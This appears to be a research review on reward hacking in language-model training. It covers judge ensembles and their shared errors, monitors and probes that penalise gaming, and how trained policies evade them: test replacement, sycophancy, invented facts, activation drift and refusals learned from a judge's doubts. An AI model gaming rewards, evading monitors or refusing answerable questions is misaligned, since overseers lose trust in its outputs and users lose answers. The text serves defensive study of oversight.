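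But an image attacker has to stay close to a given image and usually starts again with the next one. A policy can write anything, and over thousands of training steps it can learn one habit that evades the detector on most prompts. If the detector's verdicts affect the reward, training will search for such a habit without anyone having to design an attack.

The comparison also fits some layers better than others, because every detector that He and colleagues combined was a program that the attacker could run and use to compute an attack. An attacker might be able to do the same with a perturbation test or a hardened judge, but not with human ratings. The image results are therefore a stronger warning about adding another automatic judge than about correlation tracking, which relies on human ratings.

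The closest equivalent to distortion in gaming is probably the inflated score that a policy gives up to escape detection. Researchers could train one policy to evade only the strongest detector and another to evade the whole stack, then compare how much inflation each keeps. If the two kept about the same amount, the extra layers would add little, however high the stack's precision was.

A developer who monitors training has one advantage over someone defending an image classifier. A single mislabelled image can do harm, but gaming mostly affects training when it becomes common, so the developer needs to notice that it has become common, not catch every case. Suppose a detector flags 5% of honest answers and only 17% of gamed ones. If half of the answers became gamed, the share flagged would rise from 5% to 11%, which would be obvious over a few thousand answers. If the policy then learned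 to game without ever being flagged, the share would fall to 2.5%, which should also prompt an investigation. The developer would see no change only if gamed answers were flagged about as often as honest ones.

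## Ensembles of judges and the errors they share

An ensemble of judges combines several judges' scores into one, usually by averaging. An answer that fools one judge may not fool the others, so an ensemble should be harder to game than a single judge. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, gave the first clear account of how much this helps.

They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text the model read. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 judges for each task and model size. On ordinary test data these judges were almost equally accurate. Given two summaries, the largest judges picked the one people preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between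 judges.

The judges differed much more when they had to pick the best answer from a set. Two judges from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 candidates. Judges from the same pretraining run rated one another's picks more generously, which suggests they inherited some of the same mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five judges, some from five different pretraining runs and others fine-tuned from a single run. Each ensemble picked a summary from a set of candidates, and a larger reward model compared it with one from the original policy. Summaries picked by a single judge won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five judges with the same pretraining and 90% for five with different pretraining. Sharing a pretraining run therefore removed more than half of the ensemble's gain over a single judge.

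The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the judges, so it could share their errors. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences, as an evaluator. By its ratings, the ranking held on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on a chatbot task. Its ratings also showed more gaming in policies trained by reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's ratings did.

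Some gaming survived in every ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers in the preference data, so people had shown no particular liking for them. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the full ensemble and with each of three members used alone. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the number of details that could be wrong.

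Averaging the judges' scores could not remove these habits because all the judges rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the judges all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when far from their training data.

### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Judges that differ only in their random seeds are an easy target for this criticism, and judges from different companies ought to make more varied mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much variety an ensemble needs. Shihab is also one of the three researchers behind the Evaluator Stress Test. They write the score that judge j gives an answer as

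scoreⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

Here q is the true quality of the answer. The term bⱼ is how generous the judge is on that prompt in general. It is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it can't change which answer wins. The error eⱼ varies from answer to answer, and this is the part a policy can exploit. In the simplest case, it splits in two:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

All the judges share c, and uⱼ is specific to judge j. Averaging the scores tends to cancel the uⱼ terms but not c. If every judge gives extra credit for headers, that credit is part of c, and the average score contains all of it.

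Suppose there are n judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

Var(ē) = σ²(1/n + (n − 1)ρ/n)

This follows from adding up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n². A group of independent judges would have an average error with variance σ²/n, so the formula also gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

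effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent judges. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it can't exceed two. The table gives other cases.

| Judges | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
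| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

A developer with four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would gain more by lowering that correlation to 0.2 than by adding 96 judges of the same kind.

Errors are highly correlated even between models from different developers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine frontier models from seven families on 1,000 classification items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. About half of those mistakes came from labelling too many items as contradictions, which is the kind of consistent bias a policy can learn to exploit.

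The average correlation doesn't determine how often all the judges fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of a set of items, and the errors of any two have a correlation of zero. Depending on how the errors overlap, all three judges could be wrong on none of the items, an eighth of them or a quarter. Afrin and Shihab warn that their formula describes the spread of the average error, not the chance of a joint failure. Joint failures may matter more for gaming, since a policy can exploit a single one if it can reproduce it.

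Afrin and Shihab also tested an ensemble of four reward models from three families, which was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Two small language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the highest-scoring one. Compared with a single judge, the ensemble overstated the quality of its picks by 33% less for one model and 46% less for the other, but the quality lost by not picking the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%.

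Those results used another reward model to measure quality. A second test used school mathematics problems with known answers, so each solution was either right or wrong. A very small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and about 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution. Choosing the solution with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct solution for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. Averaged over all possible groups of judges, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores reliably beat the plain average.

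The ensemble therefore helped, but it still missed most of the correct solutions. The model that wrote the solutions solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

### How choosing the best answer finds the errors

Variance describes the error on a typical answer, and optimisation doesn't select typical answers. If a developer takes the highest-scoring of K equally good answers, the winner is simply the one that the judges overrate most. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much the ensemble overrates the winner on average:

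overstatement ≤ b̄ + √(2v log K)

Here b̄ is the judges' average generosity on the prompt and v measures the spread of the ensemble's average error. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance from the earlier formula. The true quality lost, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most 2√(2v log K). Generosity does not affect this bound because it applies equally to all the answers.

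Going from 32 answers to 1,024 raises the √(2v log K) term by only 41%, because the square root of a logarithm grows slowly. But adding correlated judges also helps only a little, so a larger search can cancel the benefit. Leaving generosity aside, the bound for a single judge choosing from 32 answers is the same as for four judges with a correlation of 0.5 choosing from 256, or for an unlimited number of such judges choosing from 1,024. Four independent judges would reach that bound only with about a million answers.

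The actual harm may be far smaller than the bound. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of answers, using normally distributed errors. The overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12%.

The bound is useful only if large errors are very rare, and real errors may not meet that condition. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, a step-by-step grader gave full marks to a sentence, an error about as large as the scale allowed. Such an error could be too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary answers, and so barely affect the measured variance, but still determine the result once a search finds it.

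When the search is adaptive, meaning it uses earlier scores to choose the next answer, the same bound holds under the further condition that, given everything seen so far, the next answer's error still averages zero and is no more variable than before. A search that learns which features the judges over-reward will break this condition. Once it has found that headers earn extra credit, its next answer will have headers, and that answer's expected error will be positive.

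Reinforcement learning does this, and Afrin and Shihab say that their result doesn't cover policy training where the condition can fail. Using the formula anyway would be falsely reassuring. In the runs by Wong and colleagues, the monitor graded about 100,000 attempts. Setting K to 100,000 makes the bound only 1.8 times as high as it is for 32 answers, which would suggest that a long training run is barely more dangerous than picking from a short list.

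### Why agreement doesn't show that the judges are right

A developer can't observe c or uⱼ directly, so it is tempting to use disagreement between judges as an alarm. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance between each judge's score and the ensemble's average. If the judges are equally generous, its expected value depends only on their separate errors:

disagreement = (n − 1)/n × Var(u)

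The variance of the ensemble's average error is

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/n

The shared error c doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement. If four judges have a shared error with variance 0.9 and separate errors with variance 0.1 each, their disagreement is 0.075 and the variance of their average error is 0.925. Swapping the two variances raises disagreement ninefold, to 0.675, but lowers the variance of the average error to 0.325, so the second ensemble is much safer to optimise against.

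No statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can reveal an error they all share. Suppose every judge scores answer A two points above answer B. A may be two points better, or the two may be equally good and every judge may be giving A two points for its headers. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, even if the amount differs between answers. To detect a shared error, a developer needs either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors are structured.

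This undercuts a claim by Akter and colleagues, who argue that disagreement among the members would reveal a policy that evaded a full ensemble. That is reasonable when a policy has learned one judge's quirks and the others don't share them. In their comparison, a detector based on disagreement among reward models did nearly as well as the full detector, but each policy had trained against a single judge. A policy that has to score well with every judge gains most from the errors they share, and exploiting those needn't cause any disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues' lists are an example.

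The claim is more convincing if the ensemble includes correlation tracking, since human ratings are a measure from outside.

Penalising disagreement between judges doesn't help much either. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the judges' scores from their average, so that answers the judges disagreed on earned less. The results were close to those from the plain average. The penalty acts on errors that differ between judges, which averaging already reduces, and doesn't correct the errors they share.

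Discarding disputed answers could even be harmful. Afrin and Shihab point out that it can remove answers that are merely difficult to judge while keeping those that every judge confidently overrates. They also cite Gleave and Irving, who found in 2022 that an ensemble of reward models gave uncertainty estimates that were only weakly related to the models' errors. All the models in that ensemble had started from the same language model.

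An outside measure has its own errors, especially if it is another automatic judge. The developer subtracts the same outside value from every judge's score, so random noise in that value looks like an error all the judges share, which would make the ensemble look worse than it is. If the outside judge shares the ensemble's biases, the subtraction hides them and the ensemble looks better than it is. Afrin and Shihab's estimate that four judges count as 1.5 could therefore be too low or too high.

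To deal with noise, they calculate each judge's errors against two outside measures and then take the covariance between the two sets of errors. If the measures make independent mistakes, the noise cancels. This worked in simulations, but real measures may not be good enough. Two reward models from different families, both kept out of the ensemble, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to put answers in opposite orders.

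Proving that the shared error is small would also take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that doesn't assume normally distributed errors and tested it on mathematics problems, where one outside measure was the correct answer. With 80 pairs of solutions, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance they were trying to bound was typically about 0.017, so the guarantee held but was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

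### What training does with a shared error

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens to a policy as its ensemble grows. They consider a common form of training that maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. A parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

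original probability × e^(reward/λ)

They suppose a developer draws n reward models at random from the same training process and averages them. As n grows, the true quality of the best policy's answers approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average reward equals true quality, a large ensemble works as well as a perfect judge. If it is biased, adding judges brings the result closer to that of a policy trained on the biased reward.

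This helps explain why different pretraining runs were worth the extra compute in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning converges on the average for one pretraining run, including that run's quirks. Varying the pretraining averages out those quirks too, but not the ones that come from what all the runs share, such as the kind of data they use.

A small shared bias can have a large effect because the reward appears in an exponent. Suppose 8% of a policy's answers are lists, lists are neither better nor worse than other answers, and every judge overrates them by half a point. With λ at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a list by e^2.5, about 12, regardless of the number of judges, and lists become 51% of answers. Halving λ raises the share to 93%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a modest bias could produce the jump that Eisenstein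 and colleagues saw.

The theorem is less informative about how many judges are enough. The 1/√n term is multiplied by a constant that can grow exponentially as λ shrinks. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and λ is 0.1, the constant is nearly five billion in the worst case, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee for an ensemble of five. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles.

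Judges can also share a tendency to underrate good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly, because the judge had doubted answers of that kind. The judge's doubt was a matter of degree, but the trained models refused such questions as a rule, and the refusals persisted with a jury of judges that shared the doubt. A detector that looks for inflated scores could easily miss these refusals.

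In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) report the most direct test of training against several judges. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems without giving it any correct answers. Instead, they asked an evaluator whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first the evaluator was the model being trained. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained with the correct answers.

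When Rentschler and Roberts continued training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and no longer related to the problem. Many repeated the final answer repeatedly or included empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve was smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

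Averaging logarithms makes this evidence stronger, because it gives a single firm rejection a lot of weight. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had said 31%. To keep the reward rising, the policy had to find wrong solutions that hardly any evaluator firmly rejected. However, the ensemble was not strong. One member was the policy itself, and SmolLM3 had already led to falling accuracy when used alone. Larger or more varied judges might have delayed the collapse.

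A small amount of outside information helped more than the three extra evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to the single self-evaluator and included the correct answer in 10% of its prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. They suggest that these cases anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The logarithm may also contribute, since an evaluator given the right answer will assign a wrong one a probability near zero, and the resulting penalty can outweigh many small gains from fooling it on other prompts.

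Correct answers to school mathematics problems are exact and easy to obtain. The nearest substitute for open-ended writing is human rating, which is slower and noisier, and it is unclear whether 1% would be enough there.

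## Models trained under a monitor's penalty

Correct answers kept Rentschler and Roberts's training stable, but most tasks don't come with any. A developer without them can run a gaming detector during training and subtract reward whenever it flags an output. The policy can then raise its reward by gaming less or by gaming in ways the detector misses.

In earlier experiments, training against a detector sometimes led to honesty and sometimes to concealment. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a model penalised for reasoning that reveals gaming can keep gaming while its reasoning reveals less. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that the result depends on the detector's recall, how strongly training holds the model near its starting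 point and how much the model explores. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) also found that training against a deception detector can produce either outcome.

Wong and colleagues studied what tips training one way or the other. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks, each with a loophole that the policy found without any hint that it should cheat:

| Task | What the developer wants | How the policy can game it |
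|---|---|---|
| Coding | Programs that pass the tests | Replace the tests |
| Medical chat | Answers that agree with a physician's | Agree with the patient's mistaken suggestion, for half the reward |
| Biographies | Paragraphs that are accurate, detailed and well written | Invent details, since detail counts double |

They ran every set-up ten times with different random seeds. The policy wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the monitors had only the answers or the activations that produced them as input.

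One monitor was a probe, trained on unrelated examples of deception, sycophancy or invented facts, depending on the task. The other was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described reward hacking in general but not the loophole. In the simplest design, a flagged output lost as much reward as a correct answer earned.

This design mostly failed on the coding task. All ten runs without a monitor ended in gaming, and so did most of the runs with a penalty from either monitor. The penalty also kept the policy from learning most of what it should have. The policy finished only slightly better at coding than it had started when the judge was the monitor, and slightly worse than it had started when the probe was.

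### Two kinds of evasion

A policy can evade a probe in two ways. In semantic evasion, it moves towards kinds of gaming that the probe already missed before training. In representation evasion, its internal activations shift, so the probe gives the same text a lower score.

To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues ran the policy's outputs through both the original model and the trained one. They call the difference between the probe's scores on the two models "representation drift".

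In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and representation evasion appeared only after gaming had become dominant. By the end of training, the drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval −0.37 to −0.12). A developer who examined only the finished model might therefore attribute the failure to the changed activations, when it began with the probe's original errors.

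The drift was concentrated around layer 22 of 36, the layer the probe read. Layer 18 drifted somewhat, layer 9 did not, and layers 27 and 35 moved slightly in the opposite direction. A second probe on a distant layer might therefore still work against this kind of evasion. It would help less against semantic evasion if it had learned from the same examples and had the same blind spots. It is also unclear whether the drift would stay local if the penalty covered several layers, because these runs penalised only one at a time.

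A judge reads only text, so evading it is always semantic. Wong and colleagues tested whether each of 70 features of gamed answers correlated with whether the judge caught them. For 37 features, the p-value was below 0.05, compared with the three or four expected by chance, but no correlation was stronger than 0.17. Fixing one weakness in the judge would therefore probably not have been enough to stop the evasion.

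### Random errors and learnable errors

To find out how much evasion mattered, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that a policy can't evade. They made each monitor by taking the correct labels for the policy's outputs and reversing some at random, for an accuracy of 90%, 70% or 50%. The 90% and 70% monitors suppressed gaming and preserved the policy's coding ability at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

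The 70% monitor is the more informative of the two. Before training, the real judge was 86% accurate on held-out coding answers and the probe was 76% accurate, so we would expect a 90% monitor to do better than either, but not a 70% one.

A policy can learn to exploit a monitor's errors if they depend on the output, as a real monitor's do, but not if they are random. Suppose a policy games in two styles, and the monitor catches 90% of the first and 10% of the second. If 95% of the early gaming is in the first style, the monitor's recall starts at 86%. But if successful gaming earns a reward of 3.5 and each detection subtracts 3, the first style earns 0.8 on average and the second earns 3.2. Training will favour the second style, and recall will fall towards 10%. A monitor that catches a random 70% of gaming would start with lower recall but stay at 70%.

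Policies don't learn to exploit every error they could. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a faulty checker rewarded wrong answers that contained a certain phrase. Whether the policy learned to exploit this depended on how often it already used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Phrases that were rare and tended to appear in bad answers became even rarer and did no harm. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy did not exploit a planted error that worked only half the time.

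Another checker in the arithmetic experiments accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, and training levelled off early. Egashira and colleagues then made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This removed some of the checker's errors and added none, yet the results got worse, probably because the remaining errors pushed every answer in the same direction.

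They also tried using a perfect checker on some training steps. When the faulty checker alone would have caused a plateau, using the perfect one on one step in ten prevented most of the damage. Preventing a collapse took one step in two. In most cases the policy kept the rewarded habit but also learned to reason correctly.

Random errors also do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without any reversals. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

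A developer can't get the benefit of random errors by adding noise to a real monitor. The noise would blur the difference between well-detected and poorly detected gaming, but the policy could still learn which kind is penalised less often.

### When gaming pays despite the monitor

Even a monitor that the policy can't evade will fail if gaming still earns more than honest work. In the coding task, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, and a flag cost 3. Let r be the monitor's recall, f its false positive rate and s the share of problems that the policy solves when it tries honestly. If every program compiles and all gaming succeeds, the average rewards are

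gaming: 3.5 − 3r

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f

Wong and colleagues put s at about 35% around when gaming took hold. The 90% monitor catches 90% of gaming and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. On average, gaming therefore earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25.

Setting honest work above gaming and simplifying gives

r − f > 1 − s

When the solve rate s is 35%, recall must therefore exceed the false positive rate by more than 65 percentage points. A simulated monitor with accuracy a has a recall of a and a false positive rate of 1 − a, so it breaks even when a = 1 − s/2, which is 82.5% at this solve rate.

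The table applies the same formulas to the real monitors, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Difference | Reward for gaming | Reward for honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 40 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
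| Judge | 67% | 4% | 64 | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 41 | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe was too weak for the expected penalty to outweigh the reward from gaming, even before the policy had adapted to it, so evasion may not be the main reason it failed. With the judge, the expected penalty and the reward were nearly equal, and a small loss of recall would have made gaming the better strategy.

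By these figures, the judge should have been a much better deterrent than the 70% simulated monitor, but it did no better. This is good evidence that learnable errors weaken deterrence more than their number implies. The simulated monitor's recall stayed at 70% throughout training, while the judge's accuracy dropped sharply.

But gaming still yielded about twice as much reward as honest work under the 70% monitor. The real monitors failed in most runs, so matching them is a low standard. Random errors keep a monitor from getting worse, but they don't make a weak monitor strong enough to deter gaming.

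Problems also differ in ways the averages don't show. If the policy never solves a problem, an honest attempt earns only 0.2 under the 90% monitor, while gaming still earns 0.8. With a penalty of 3, only a perfect monitor could stop gaming from earning more than an honest attempt on such problems.

This may be one reason why easier problems helped. Wong and colleagues compared a training set on which the policy initially solved 20% of problems with one on which it solved 49%. At a solve rate of 49%, the break-even accuracy falls to 75.5%. Even without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easier set ended in gaming, compared with all runs on the harder set, and gaming started about 70 steps later on average. The formula can't explain this, since unmonitored gaming always earns more reward than honest work unless the policy solves every problem. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers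 reinforce honest work before the policy finds the loophole. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not just delayed the gaming.

Doubling the penalty to 6 also halves the required difference between recall and the false positive rate, from 65 percentage points to 32.5, which even the 70% simulated monitor would meet. With a real monitor, though, a heavier penalty gives the policy more to gain from evasion.

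### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's threshold and whether the penalty was fixed or grew with the monitor's score. They measured a monitor's influence as its average penalty divided by the rest of the reward, over the first 20 steps. Greater influence correlated with less gaming (−0.65) and, much more weakly, with more representation drift (−0.24).

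When penalties were small or rare, the policy gamed without first learning to evade the monitor, because the penalties were too weak to discourage it. In 40% of runs with a penalty that grew with the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct program, the policy degenerated. It stopped solving problems and produced worthless answers that the probe scored as harmless. Training compares answers to the same problem, so when the monitor penalises nearly all of them, a worthless answer that escapes the penalty scores well by comparison. Overall, only 12 of 670 runs degenerated, two of them for a different reason.

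A policy can learn to evade a monitor from false alarms alone. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never gamed, but the probe wrongly flagged about 60% of its outputs at the start. By step 400 it flagged almost none. The policy's activations had drifted throughout the run, and when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a stored set of gamed answers, its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%. If the policy had found the loophole later, the monitor would have missed about half of the gaming, and the policy's outputs would have given the developer no warning.

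This was a single run, but a more accurate probe had a similar problem. Wong and colleagues trained it on gamed answers from three earlier runs of the coding task. When they repeated those three runs with the probe's penalty, there was no gaming and no drift. In runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed gaming, but the drift reached −0.32, at least as large as with the original probe. A developer could catch such drift by keeping a fixed set of known gamed answers and regularly checking whether the monitor still flags them.

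Results from Jiang and colleagues look more favourable to strong penalties. In their coding task, a passing solution earned 1, and an activation-based monitor could subtract up to a chosen maximum. Without a penalty, 82% of passing solutions in one set of runs were cheats. With a maximum penalty of 0.5, the share was still 81%, because a detected cheat earned more than an honest failure. The share fell to 30% with a maximum of 1 and to 3% with a maximum of 10, and the monitor remained accurate.

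However, their policies were trained on fewer than 3,000 attempts (eight per step for 120 to 360 steps), compared with about 100,000 in the runs by Wong and colleagues. The monitor had also been trained on a large set of labelled attempts at the same kind of task. The results show that a strong penalty can work for a while with a well-matched monitor, but they don't show that it would keep working over longer training.

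### Discarding flagged outputs instead

A developer can also discard flagged outputs, so that training neither rewards nor punishes them. Wong and colleagues call this screening. Screening with a probe completely prevented representation drift, presumably because training no longer pushed the policy away from what the probe flagged. But gaming that the probe missed still earned full reward, so policies continued to game by semantic evasion. With a judge, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

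Screening failed in four of ten runs even with a perfect monitor. It discarded every output that met the definition of gaming, which was replacing the tests and failing the real ones. Outputs that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data, as did failed attempts at gaming. The policy therefore kept learning to replace the tests, which led to gaming. A penalty would have discouraged gaming, whereas screening only removed examples of it from the training data.

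The monitor's labels therefore matter as much as its accuracy. Similarly, when Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on shortcuts that had succeeded, most of the detectors rated shortcut attempts as *less* suspicious than honest work on problems where the policy could edit the tests. Training on all attempts, successful or not, fixed this.

A more sensitive monitor is another way to remove the near misses, but it will also discard more honest work and leave the policy with fewer examples to learn from at each step.

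### Whether evasion carries over to other monitors

Layering helps only if another monitor can still catch a policy that has learned to evade the first. Wong and colleagues tested this on three of the coding runs that used Qwen3 235B as the monitor. They had three other judges, not used in training, grade the same outputs. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Judge | Accuracy before training | Recall before training | Fall in accuracy |
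|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, used in training | 86% | 67% | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87% | 84% | 34 (19 to 50) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 87% | 33 (14 to 51) |
| GLM 5.1 | 85% | 67% | 30 (12 to 48) |

The paper doesn't specify whether these percentage falls are relative or in percentage points. They are probably in percentage points, because the paper describes an 86.2% fall in gaming as full suppression. If they are relative, each judge's final accuracy would be only about two to six points higher.

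The other judges' accuracy fell 70% to 80% as much as that of the judge the policy had trained against. Some of this loss may reflect more gaming rather than better disguise. If accuracy is measured over honest and gamed outputs together, it approaches recall as the share of gamed outputs rises. A policy that gamed every output and disguised none would then have lowered Qwen3 235B's accuracy from 86% to 67% and GLM 5.1's from 85% to 67%, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's and Kimi K2.5's by only three to five points.

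Removing that effect leaves falls of about 25 points for Qwen3 235B, 31 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 28 for Kimi K2.5 and 12 for GLM 5.1. So two judges not used in training may have been fooled as badly as the one the policy was trained against. Three runs are too few to rank the judges, but we would expect this pattern from the shared errors that limit ensembles of judges. All four judges also used the same prompt, which may have given them some common weaknesses. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might not share these weaknesses.

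Evasion carried over much less between detectors that use different information. Jiang and colleagues penalised a policy with a classifier based on word statistics. At first, it scored a random shortcut above a random honest solution 96% of the time. By step 240, that had fallen to 14%, and 46% of passing solutions in training were cheating. Their activation-based detector, which had not affected the reward, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

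The policy had changed its wording, which was all the classifier could measure. A penalty based on the code's structure and the values written into it remained effective over the same period, with cheating at 1.2%. A developer with two good detectors of different kinds might therefore do better to train against one and keep the other out of training.

### Improved designs

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard training examples with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When they used probes, they discarded flagged outputs instead of penalising them.

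The evidence for using a more capable judge came from the coding task. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were about equally accurate as judges before training, but GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy as training went on. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B and about 12% before any training. Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, so it doesn't reliably improve a judge.

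The simple probe penalty had not reduced gaming at all on medical chat, but the improved version lowered it by 22 points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. It also lowered performance by about one point. The improved judge reduced gaming as much without lowering performance.

The medical probe was a poor detector by ordinary standards. At the threshold used, it caught 75% of gaming but also flagged 48% of honest answers, which screening then discarded. A flag from such a monitor would mean little to a human reviewer. The probe was still useful for training, where discarding an honest answer only slightly reduces what the policy learns.

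On biographies, the improved judge stopped the gaming, reducing it by 86 points, while the simple judge penalty had not reduced it at all. The more capable judge and the lower threshold accounted for most of the gain. But stopping the model from inventing claims did not fully restore accuracy. The reference text supported 23% of claims before training, 32% with the improved judge, and 49% for a policy trained without the loophole.

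The improved probe reduced gaming on biographies by only nine points, and both the easier examples and the screening seem to have made it slightly less effective. It detected 68% of gamed biographies from earlier runs but only about 30% of the gaming that emerged in the new runs.

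## Detectors prepared for a policy that changes

A detector built before training may face gaming unlike the examples it was built on, as the biography probe did. Two designs from 2026 are meant to address this. One trains the detector against a policy that is trying to evade it. The other builds the detector from written examples of gaming before the policy starts to game, and depends on it still working afterwards.

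### Training an Auditor against a Hacker

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reward model whose weights stay fixed. A policy called the Hacker learns to earn high scores from it, while a small network called the Auditor learns to recognise answers that don't deserve their scores. The Auditor reads the reward model's activations just before the final score, not the answers. The idea is that undeserved scores depend on different internal features from deserved ones.

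The Auditor's output, A, is its estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker learns to maximise

R + 0.5 × log A − 0.1 × KL

Here R is the reward model's score and KL measures how far the Hacker has moved from its starting point. The logarithm penalises obvious exploits heavily. An answer with A at 0.9 loses 0.05, while one with A at 0.01 loses 2.3.

The Auditor learns from genuine examples, which are answers that people preferred in the reward model's training data, and from exploits by the Hacker. The exploits include the Hacker's latest answers and up to 1,000 older ones that once fooled the Auditor, so that it doesn't forget old tricks. After a warm-up period, the Auditor learns only when it rates the Hacker's recent answers above 0.5 on average, which stops it from getting too far ahead of the Hacker.

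Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy from the Hacker's original starting point, with the reward

R × A^γ

They set γ to 2 for sycophancy and length, and to 3 for code. In one test, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2 and these averages, a reward model score of 0.9 would fall to 0.71 for a genuine answer and 0.04 for an exploit. The rule works only if scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small A would raise it.

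### How much of the improvement came from detection

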